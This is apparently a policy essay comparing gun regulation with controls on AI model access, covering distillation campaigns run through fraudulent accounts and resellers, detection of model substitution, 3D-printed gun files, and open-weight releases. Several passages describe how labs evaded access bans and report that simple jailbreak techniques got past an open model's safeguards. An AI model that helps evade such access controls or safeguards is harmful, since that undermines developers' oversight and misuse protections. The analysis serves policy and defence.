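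Advocates of gun control attribute the same street market to gaps in the law. Dealer checks force barred buyers to find a private seller or a straw buyer, and closing those routes should make guns scarcer and more expensive for them. They say California failed because officials did not enforce the law and the records were poor. That may be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it would be more convincing if a state with strict enforcement and no permit requirement had clearly reduced its homicides.

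The permit studies are the best evidence that controlling buyers can reduce killings, though I would not put much weight on a particular percentage.

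## False accounts, resellers and the copying of AI models through their outputs

A straw buyer passes the background check and then hands the gun to someone the dealer never meets. An AI company has the same problem when one person opens an account and another uses it. In 2026 American developers and officials accused Chinese AI laboratories of using false accounts and resellers to reach models that were closed to them, and of training their own models on the outputs.

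In this kind of training, called distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student learns only some of what the teacher can do, but it keeps what it has learned after the teacher's owner closes the developer's account. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by Alibaba.

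### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese laboratories had evaded this ban. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the accounts to it |
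|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, scores for other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
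| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Most of the requests would have looked harmless on their own. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Across the campaigns, accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A company that reviewed its customers one at a time would probably have missed the campaigns.

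Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It described its evidence but did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the report.

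### The September advisory

On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that since at least late 2024 the six had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process and generate) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it.

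The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so no customer check could have kept it from Moonshot. These problems are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but they do not disprove its main accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's separate report.

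None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In July the commerce ministry had rejected a similar accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET).

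That July accusation came from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates are a good argument against the claim that Kimi K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out some copying. Fable had also been available for three days in June, before the Commerce Department's order, and a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, when most of the work is done.

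### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

If distillation explains most of China's progress, better customer checks could slow its laboratories considerably. The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, took a middle position, calling theft through distillation "part of the reason", Just Security reported.

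The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much a model gained from copied answers. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion copied ones are a tiny share, but worked solutions to difficult problems teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Nobody outside the companies can do that for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's R1.

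Distillation may also matter less over time. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios himself argued in an April memo that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that a developer who relies too heavily on distillation ends up waiting for others' breakthroughs.

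A copied model can be useful without matching the original. A smaller model with one copied skill may be enough for a narrow military task. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Buying access from a reseller

Plenty of companies resell access to AI models legitimately. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers use many developers' models through one account. But Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has studied a grey market that serves people the developers exclude. In this market, a reseller sends customers' requests through accounts it controls and passes back the answers. The developer sees the reseller's accounts and may not know that anyone else is involved.

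Qian found that the resellers' customers include students, professors, hobbyists and programmers, some of whom pay as little as a tenth of the official price. Most are not building rival models. They take a considerable risk, because the reseller can read everything they send, including their employers' code. Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit by selling records of these exchanges, which could be used to train models. Qian notes that nobody has verified how often this happens or who the buyers are. If it is common, a laboratory could train on Claude's answers without having an account, and a check on account holders would not find the laboratory.

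Customers cannot easily tell what they are buying either. A reseller can advertise an expensive model but send the requests to a cheap one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *KBF*. They ask the genuine model obscure factual questions and keep the ones it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Then they put those questions to the reseller and count the mismatches. Even a genuine model sometimes changes its answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on 4.3 percent of the questions, so the test allows for that rate plus a margin of error. It flags a reseller only if the genuine model would produce that many mismatches less than 5 percent of the time.

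In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and flagged none of the 16 genuine models. Fang and colleagues then ran it on 28 real endpoints, each a single model offered by a single reseller. It flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. The worst of the seven, sold as Claude Opus 4.6, gave mismatched answers 47.9 percent of the time, while two others were close to the threshold. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

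A flag shows that the answers differ from the genuine model's, but not why. The obvious explanation is that the reseller substituted another model, especially for the cheap versions, but the test cannot rule out an unusual configuration. It also does not identify the reseller's customers. It does show that a reseller's account of its own business may be unreliable. After a cyberattack, an invoice for Claude would not prove that the attacker had used Claude, and a reseller willing to lie to customers about the model might also lie to investigators about the customers.

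### The hidden user

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Abramski*, that the seller must know who is really buying, also applies to grey-market resale. Resellers mix their customers' requests together under false names, which makes the few dangerous customers harder to find among harmless ones, such as a student in Shanghai who uses Claude for homework.

A straw purchase puts at most a few guns in the wrong hands, while one AI account can serve many hidden users at once. Anthropic found a single resale network running more than 20,000 accounts. Police can recover a trafficked gun, but a laboratory that has trained a model on Claude's answers keeps that model even if Anthropic closes every account involved. If the laboratory then publishes the weights, people who never dealt with Anthropic or the reseller can run a partial substitute for Claude.

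A gun dealer knows very little about sales at other shops. A trafficker can send straw buyers to ten dealers, and each dealer will see only one ordinary sale. ATF might connect the sales after police recover some of the guns, but people may have been shot by then. An AI developer sees all the accounts on its own service and can notice when hundreds of them ask for the same thing. It can then act while the campaign is still running, as it could have done with MiniMax.

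This advantage is greatest against large campaigns. Collecting 5,000 answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, would be hard to notice among millions of ordinary requests, and so would a single criminal who bought access from a reseller to get help with one attack. Developers can still refuse a dangerous request whoever sends it, but they would have trouble identifying the sender or keeping that person from coming back.

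### Punishing the front buyer

A straw buyer of a gun risks years in prison, but someone who opens an AI account for an undisclosed user mostly risks losing the account. Congress could make it a crime to lie about who will use a restricted model, or to obtain access for someone while knowing that the law bars that person from using it.

Such a law would need to target the deception, because distillation itself is not illegal. It would also need an exception for ordinary software companies, whose customers often use a model through the company's account. A firm that openly puts Claude in its accounting program should not be treated like one that pretends to be the only user.

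The threat of prison would deter an American who rents out a verified account or runs a front company more than it would deter a reseller in China. Some accounts also have no named holder who could be prosecuted. A straw buyer of a gun has to show identification in person, whereas the name on a fraudulent account may be invented or stolen. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence that the named person had knowingly taken part.

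### Making resellers keep records

Gun law requires each business between the maker and the buyer to have a license. A similar law for AI could require resellers to register, verify their customers and answer investigators' questions. Resellers could also attach a code to each customer's requests, so the developer could spot suspicious patterns without learning anyone's name.

This would work well for established resellers and cloud companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose. Grey-market resellers would ignore it, as they already ignore Chinese law. Qian says that it is illegal to offer an AI service in China without registering it, but that small resellers usually escape punishment. In July, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but, according to a US official, promised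 nothing concrete.

Registration would still help developers decide whom to supply. They could refuse bulk resale to anyone not on the register and close accounts for hidden resale. Regulators could run tests like Fang's on registered resellers, since an audit in that study cost at most about $0.67 once the questions were ready. The tests would catch a reseller selling the wrong model, but finding one that hides its customers would require inspecting its records.

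### Sharing reports between companies

AI companies have no shared equivalent of the gun background check, so a customer banned by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google. The September advisory says Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers, and it recommends that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their observations. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House planned to give companies information about distillation campaigns and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International.

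This looks like the most promising of the remedies borrowed from gun law, because there are few frontier developers, they already collect the relevant data, and they do not need Beijing's cooperation. But a programmer whom one company wrongly reports could lose access to every leading model on the same day. Companies should therefore treat a report from a rival as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and tell banned customers how to appeal.

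The advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This suggestion is harder to defend because, as The Next Web objects, every customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. A gun dealer who suspects a straw purchase, by contrast, must refuse the sale. An AI company that refuses openly reveals its suspicion, but it also gives an honest customer the chance to complain.

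### Privacy and competition

To find coordinated accounts, a company has to monitor everybody's accounts. It can limit the intrusion by looking at timing, volume and payment details before anyone reads a conversation, and by sharing those details instead of customers' prompts. Qian argues that each new identity check creates a market for ways around it, and that this market now includes the identities of real people in poor countries. Criminals can reuse those identities for financial fraud. Checks are still useful because they make false accounts more expensive, but the risk to these people is a good reason to reserve the most intrusive checks for the most dangerous capabilities.

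The competition objection starts from American developers' commercial interest in stopping distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems. Several experts told Shen's newspaper or wrote online that a model's output is not copyrighted and that the accusations were political. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American developers face lawsuits of their own for training on other people's work without permission. If these companies pooled their lists of banned customers, they could exclude a start-up that threatened their business as easily as they could exclude a criminal. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to refuse customers, so Congress would probably have to specify what the companies may share and for what purpose.

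Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using Claude to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. That is plausible, since training a model on Claude's answers about coding would not necessarily reproduce Claude's refusals. But Anthropic's February report included no tests of the three laboratories' models, and the laboratories mostly sought coding and reasoning ability, which any competitor would want. A customer-check law would be easier to justify if it covered access to specified dangerous capabilities and left ordinary disputes over copying to contract and intellectual-property law.

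## Files for 3D-printed guns

Gun law also has a problem with copying, because people can now make guns at home from computer files and a 3D printer. The Gun Control Act mostly regulates businesses, so someone who makes a gun for their own use needs no federal licence, and no dealer checks them. The gun usually has no serial number, so police have little to trace.

Police recovered and reported about 1,600 privately made guns, often called ghost guns, in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). Those counts include guns assembled from kits, and the Justice Department did not say how many came from 3D printers. Police may also have got better at recognising and reporting these weapons. But in California, the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17 percent in 2025, to 37 percent below its 2021 level,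 according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

### Kits

In 2022 ATF issued a rule that required gun-building kits to have serial numbers and kit sellers to follow the same rules as sellers of finished guns. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Court reasoned that the word "weapon" in the Gun Control Act can cover "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear", as Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

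The decision did not settle how unfinished an object can be before it stops counting as a gun. Defense Distributed (2025), a later brief in the same litigation, complained that the Court had classified only one kit and drawn no clear boundary. The brief came from a Texas company that sells gun-making products and publishes gun files. Its complaint is reasonable for a company selling something less complete, but does little to help one whose kit plainly makes a pistol.

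Design files are harder to regulate than kits because users can share them with each other for free, without going through a seller. The government can require anyone who sells kits to get a licence and check customers, as it does with any gun shop.

### The Liberator

According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, Cody Wilson co-founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make gun regulation technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 the company published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to remove them. It argued that the files were technical data under the arms export rules, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export that needed government permission.

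The Commerce Department used a related argument in June 2026, when it treated foreigners' access to two Claude models as an export. The argument fits gun files better, because anyone who downloaded the Liberator files received a copy, whereas Anthropic's customers never received the models' weights.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government could not require approval before publication. The Cato Institute filed a brief in support, arguing that the company was distributing computer code to Americans and was not in the business of distributing arms (Cato Institute, *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State*).

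In 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to let the company republish the files while the case continued. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that the company could still publish later if the court wrongly delayed publication, but that nobody could recall the files if the court wrongly allowed it. The dissenting judge replied that the majority was not taking free speech seriously, and that the export rules let officials refuse permission with almost no court review.

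The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company supply its files to customers in the United States. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free-speech grounds.

By then it was too late to contain the files. The company's lawyers say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that its publications in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to millions of downloads. They have a reason to stress how widely the files spread, but the exact number hardly matters, since anyone with one copy can make more.

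### New Jersey's law

New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company in July 2018, and it took the files off its website. For a few months it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or certain parts, unless the recipient is registered or licensed as a gun maker under state law. Printing the guns without a licence is a separate offence.

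The ban on distribution covers selling the files, sharing them for free, and offering them. New Jersey later raised the offence from a third-degree to a second-degree crime, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

New Jersey's law specifies who may receive the files rather than who may not, as the government's June list of approved users did for Mythos. But it requires everyone who has the files, including people unknown to the state, to check whether a recipient is eligible.

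Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 with its own customer check. It refuses people outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. This differs slightly from New Jersey's test, since someone could hold a federal dealer's licence without being registered with the state as a manufacturer. Even a perfect check would cover only the copies the company itself distributes.

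### When code counts as speech

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the New Jersey law as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. After years of arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, three judges of the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the case on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) rejects the claim that all computer code is speech.

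Earlier courts had mostly ruled the other way. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people can read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

Krause thought the comparison with music failed because playing or composing music is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something. Robbing a bank might teach people how to rob banks, but that does not make the robbery speech. The opinion also cites rulings that treat aeronautical charts as technical tools, like a compass, even though the charts convey information.

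Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court has to look at the particular code and consider:

1. Its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or the machine-readable version, called object code.
2. How people use it in practice.
3. Who is communicating through it, and with whom or what.
4. Whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both.
5. What it communicates, if anything.

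The First Amendment covers code that passes this test, but the government may still be able to restrict it if a court finds the government's reasons good enough. Code with no expressive purpose or use isn't covered, so a court wouldn't weigh those reasons under the First Amendment.

### What the plaintiffs failed to plead

The court dismissed the complaint partly because the plaintiffs had not explained which of their files the New Jersey law covered. They listed both design formats and ordinary text files, including some about federal gun laws, which the state had not restricted. Even "files concerning" the Liberator could have been about the pistol's history.

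The plaintiffs also had not explained what made the relevant files expressive. They asserted in their complaint that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not say what ideas the files conveyed or how people used them. The trial judge had told them what information was missing and let them amend the complaint. They declined, so their case depended on the broad claim that code is speech.

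The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech, how strictly to judge New Jersey's law if they are, or whether the law is an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. It rejected the argument that the law was too vague. It dismissed the claim based on the right to bear arms because nobody had alleged that the law stopped them from printing a gun.

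Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. Everytown Law's campaign lawyers titled their account *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, which overstates the ruling, because the court left most of the constitutional questions open. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the ruling to legal technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. That is closer to what the court decided, but it plays down the new test, which will make later challenges harder to bring.

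### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case in August 2026. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court's request suggests that at least one justice was interested. By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

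Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered what the code does too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code which communicates is speech, then considers what the code does when it judges the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher must explain an unfamiliar technology in detail before the government has to justify the restriction. A federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the ruling.

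The plaintiffs have a fairly good argument that the appeals courts disagree. But the petition also raises the question of whether the case should have gone back to Texas, and the justices could settle that without addressing code. If they decline to hear the case, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding on federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

### From the file to the printer

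Because states cannot recall the files, some have turned to regulating 3D printers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first such law on 27 May 2026, according to *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (PoliticsNY, 2026). The law will require 3D printers sold in the state to compare each design with a library of gun parts and block any design that is too similar. Experts will first write standards for the software. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the experts decide it is not yet feasible. New York also made it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without the required licences.

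The state may build the library itself and include scans of guns that police have seized. The New York State Senate's *837 AA*, the relevant section of state law, requires the library to be available to printer makers, qualified software vendors and experts. The state must forbid them to publish the contents, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (2026). The state will therefore collect the files it wants to keep out of circulation and give them to selected recipients, any of whom could leak them.

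California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The law is much weaker than the version state senators considered in June. That version would have banned sales of printers without blocking technology and set up an official list of approved models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026). An earlier version would also have made it a crime to disable the technology to make guns.

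Under the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

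If the department found a suitable standard at its first check and took the full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030, but it might never start. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) called the bill "a phantom regulation". That description is hard to dispute for now, but it is better to wait for evidence that the technology works than to require something nobody can build.

### Can a printer recognise a gun?

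A company that makes shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, calls automatic detection effectively impossible because a part's shape does not reveal how someone intends to use it. A gun barrel and an ordinary tube, for example, can look much the same.

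They may be describing different tasks. Software should be able to recognise a close copy of a file in its library, but it will have more trouble with a part redesigned to avoid a match. If the printer's maker loosens the matching criteria to catch redesigned parts, the printer will wrongly block more pipes and hooks.

The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but told Lieb that they are "not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print them elsewhere. The laws also do not affect the printers people already own. The association estimates that there are more than three million printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012.

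A block could still stop people who would not go to much trouble to get around it. Everytown's *Leading the Way, California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation* cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Someone that committed might well have found a way around a block, but a teenager trying to print a gun once might not. Barros Farrar points out that laws often change behaviour just by removing the easy option.

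A printer has to inspect every design to find the few that are for guns. If it sends the designs to a remote server, the company running the server could see unreleased products or private artwork. Checking them inside the printer would avoid this, but the owner would then have the blocking software and could try to alter it. *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (June 2026), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that amendments to the California bill had failed to address the risks to privacy and speech.

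Another concern is that governments or companies will find other uses for the software. Once printers check designs against a list, somebody could add protest symbols to it, or spare parts that a manufacturer wants to sell itself. Neither state plans this. A legislature could reduce the risk by restricting the list to gun parts by law.

Printer blocking resembles the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks. But Anthropic runs its classifiers on servers it controls, and can update them for everyone when somebody finds a way past them. A printer's owner can disconnect it from the internet and keep the old software. A safeguard built into a model whose weights anyone can download has the same weakness.

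### What the ruling could mean for model weights

The Third Circuit did not discuss AI models, so applying its test to them requires inference. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, but that much will depend on how expressive judges think the code is. On that basis, a law against publishing certain weights would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, though a developer would also have good arguments against it.

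Model weights look more functional than most source code, because nobody can read them like a program and most people who download them want to run the model. A court could see that use as closer to operating a machine than to reading somebody's ideas.

A developer could argue that weights do nothing until other software loads them. Defense Distributed made the same argument about its files, calling them "mere information stores", and the Third Circuit did not find it sufficient. A better argument would be that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them lets others test the developer's scientific claims. Evidence that experts used source code to express ideas persuaded a Ninth Circuit panel in a 1999 encryption case, though the opinion was later withdrawn. An AI company could provide similar evidence, so its case might well survive the stage at which Defense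 Distributed's failed.

Speech protection would not necessarily defeat the law. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated software for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the software did. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to defend if it covered only models with specific, demonstrated dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It also should not cover research papers, much as New Jersey's law does not cover text files about gun legislation.

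Requiring official permission before publication would be legally riskier than banning a defined category of model weights, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The dissenting judge in the 2016 gun-file case objected to giving officials wide discretion with little oversight. Clear criteria, a deadline and prompt court review would answer part of that objection, and applicants for a gun dealer's licence already get all three.

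A customer check for API access should face fewer problems of this kind because the developer keeps the weights and is not trying to publish them. A refused customer might claim a right to receive the model's answers, but that argument differs from the one about gun files.

The Fifth Circuit's 2016 reasoning could help a government seeking to block the release of a new model's weights during a lawsuit. A judge might accept that a delay does less lasting harm than a release nobody can reverse. That argument is much weaker once people have downloaded the weights, because an order to the developer would not affect their copies.

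## Open-weight models and the cost of a single leak

In November 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that US officials accuse of copying Claude, put a powerful model beyond the reach of any such order by publishing its weights. It had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October through its apps and API, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. For the twelve days before publication, Moonshot could have asked every customer for a passport, logged their requests and closed suspicious accounts. After that, it had no way to check who was using the model.

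A download site could check its visitors, but one of them could still post the file elsewhere. Forkast points out that people can copy the 1.4 terabytes of weights for the earlier Kimi K3, run them on machines with no internet connection and quickly remove the safeguards. Genians, a South Korean security firm, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had already experimented with running language models on its own machines, where no seller sees the requests.

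### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous before publishing it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

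Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores on the same test.

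| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, test version without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removals raised the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Most of the skill probably comes from a general ability to write and debug code, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Somebody with the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, because a model does not learn it from practice at coding.

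Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because the test is Moonshot's own. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data. A government inspector could test a published model's hacking skills but would have to trust the developer about what went into it. Even so, few developers publish a comparison with and without filtering, and a regulator could reasonably ask others for one.

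### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot released the weights. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Some earlier models had similar gaps at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Closed-model developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between laboratories could be wider.

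Open models are further behind on hacking. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a gap of six to seven months by comparing closed models with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two estimates are closer than they look, since Epoch's gap is counted back from late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) and would have been about two months shorter when GLM-5.3 came out. Epoch also published its figure before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

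In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never took control, while the best closed models succeeded on 20 of the flaws on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the testers had switched off the closed American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

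For a criminal without verified access to Claude or GPT, the alternative to an open-weight model is a version of those models that refuses most such requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. The research was done for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers had a similar experience with Kimi K3. An open-weight model that is months behind may therefore already be the best hacking tool available to someone the American companies have refused.

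### One lost gun, one lost model

A developer could instead give the weights only to recipients it has checked. Suppose there are *n* of them, and each independently leaks with probability *p*. If they had received guns, the expected number of lost guns would be *np*. With weights, a single leak can make the model available to everyone, so what matters is the chance that at least one recipient leaks. One recipient keeps the model safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives:

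chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses a *p* of 0.5 percent, or one recipient in 200.

| Checked recipients | Expected number of lost guns | Chance that the model leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

A gun seller with 200 customers and this failure rate would lose about one gun. People could die as a result, but the other 199 customers would still have their guns, and nobody else would have gained one. An AI developer with the same number of customers and the same failure rate would more likely than not lose control of its model completely.

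Better checks also help less than they do for guns. Halving *p* halves the expected number of lost guns, however many customers there are. For the model, it cuts the chance of a leak from 63 to 39 percent with 200 recipients, but only from 99 to 92 percent with 1,000. To reduce the chance to 5 percent with 200 recipients, the developer would need a leak rate of about one in 3,900, roughly a twentieth of the assumed rate. It could also reach 5 percent by keeping the original checks and limiting access to ten recipients.

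The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.5 percent is an illustration, not an estimate, and covers the whole period in which secrecy matters. If it were the risk in each year, the chance of a leak from 200 recipients would reach about 87 percent after two years.
- Recipients fail independently. If many of them use the same cloud company, one break-in could expose them all, but the chance of having no leak would also be higher for the same average risk. In the extreme case where all the recipients leak together or none do, the chance is just 0.5 percent.
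- All recipients are equally careful. If one of ten had a 30 percent risk, the overall chance would rise from 5 to 33 percent, and thieves will look for that recipient.
- A leaked copy reaches the public. A spy agency that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, which is dangerous in a different way.

None of this applies to API access. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic kept Mythos on servers it controlled. If it had sent each partner the weights, it would have been relying on all 200 to protect them.

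### What else gun law can do

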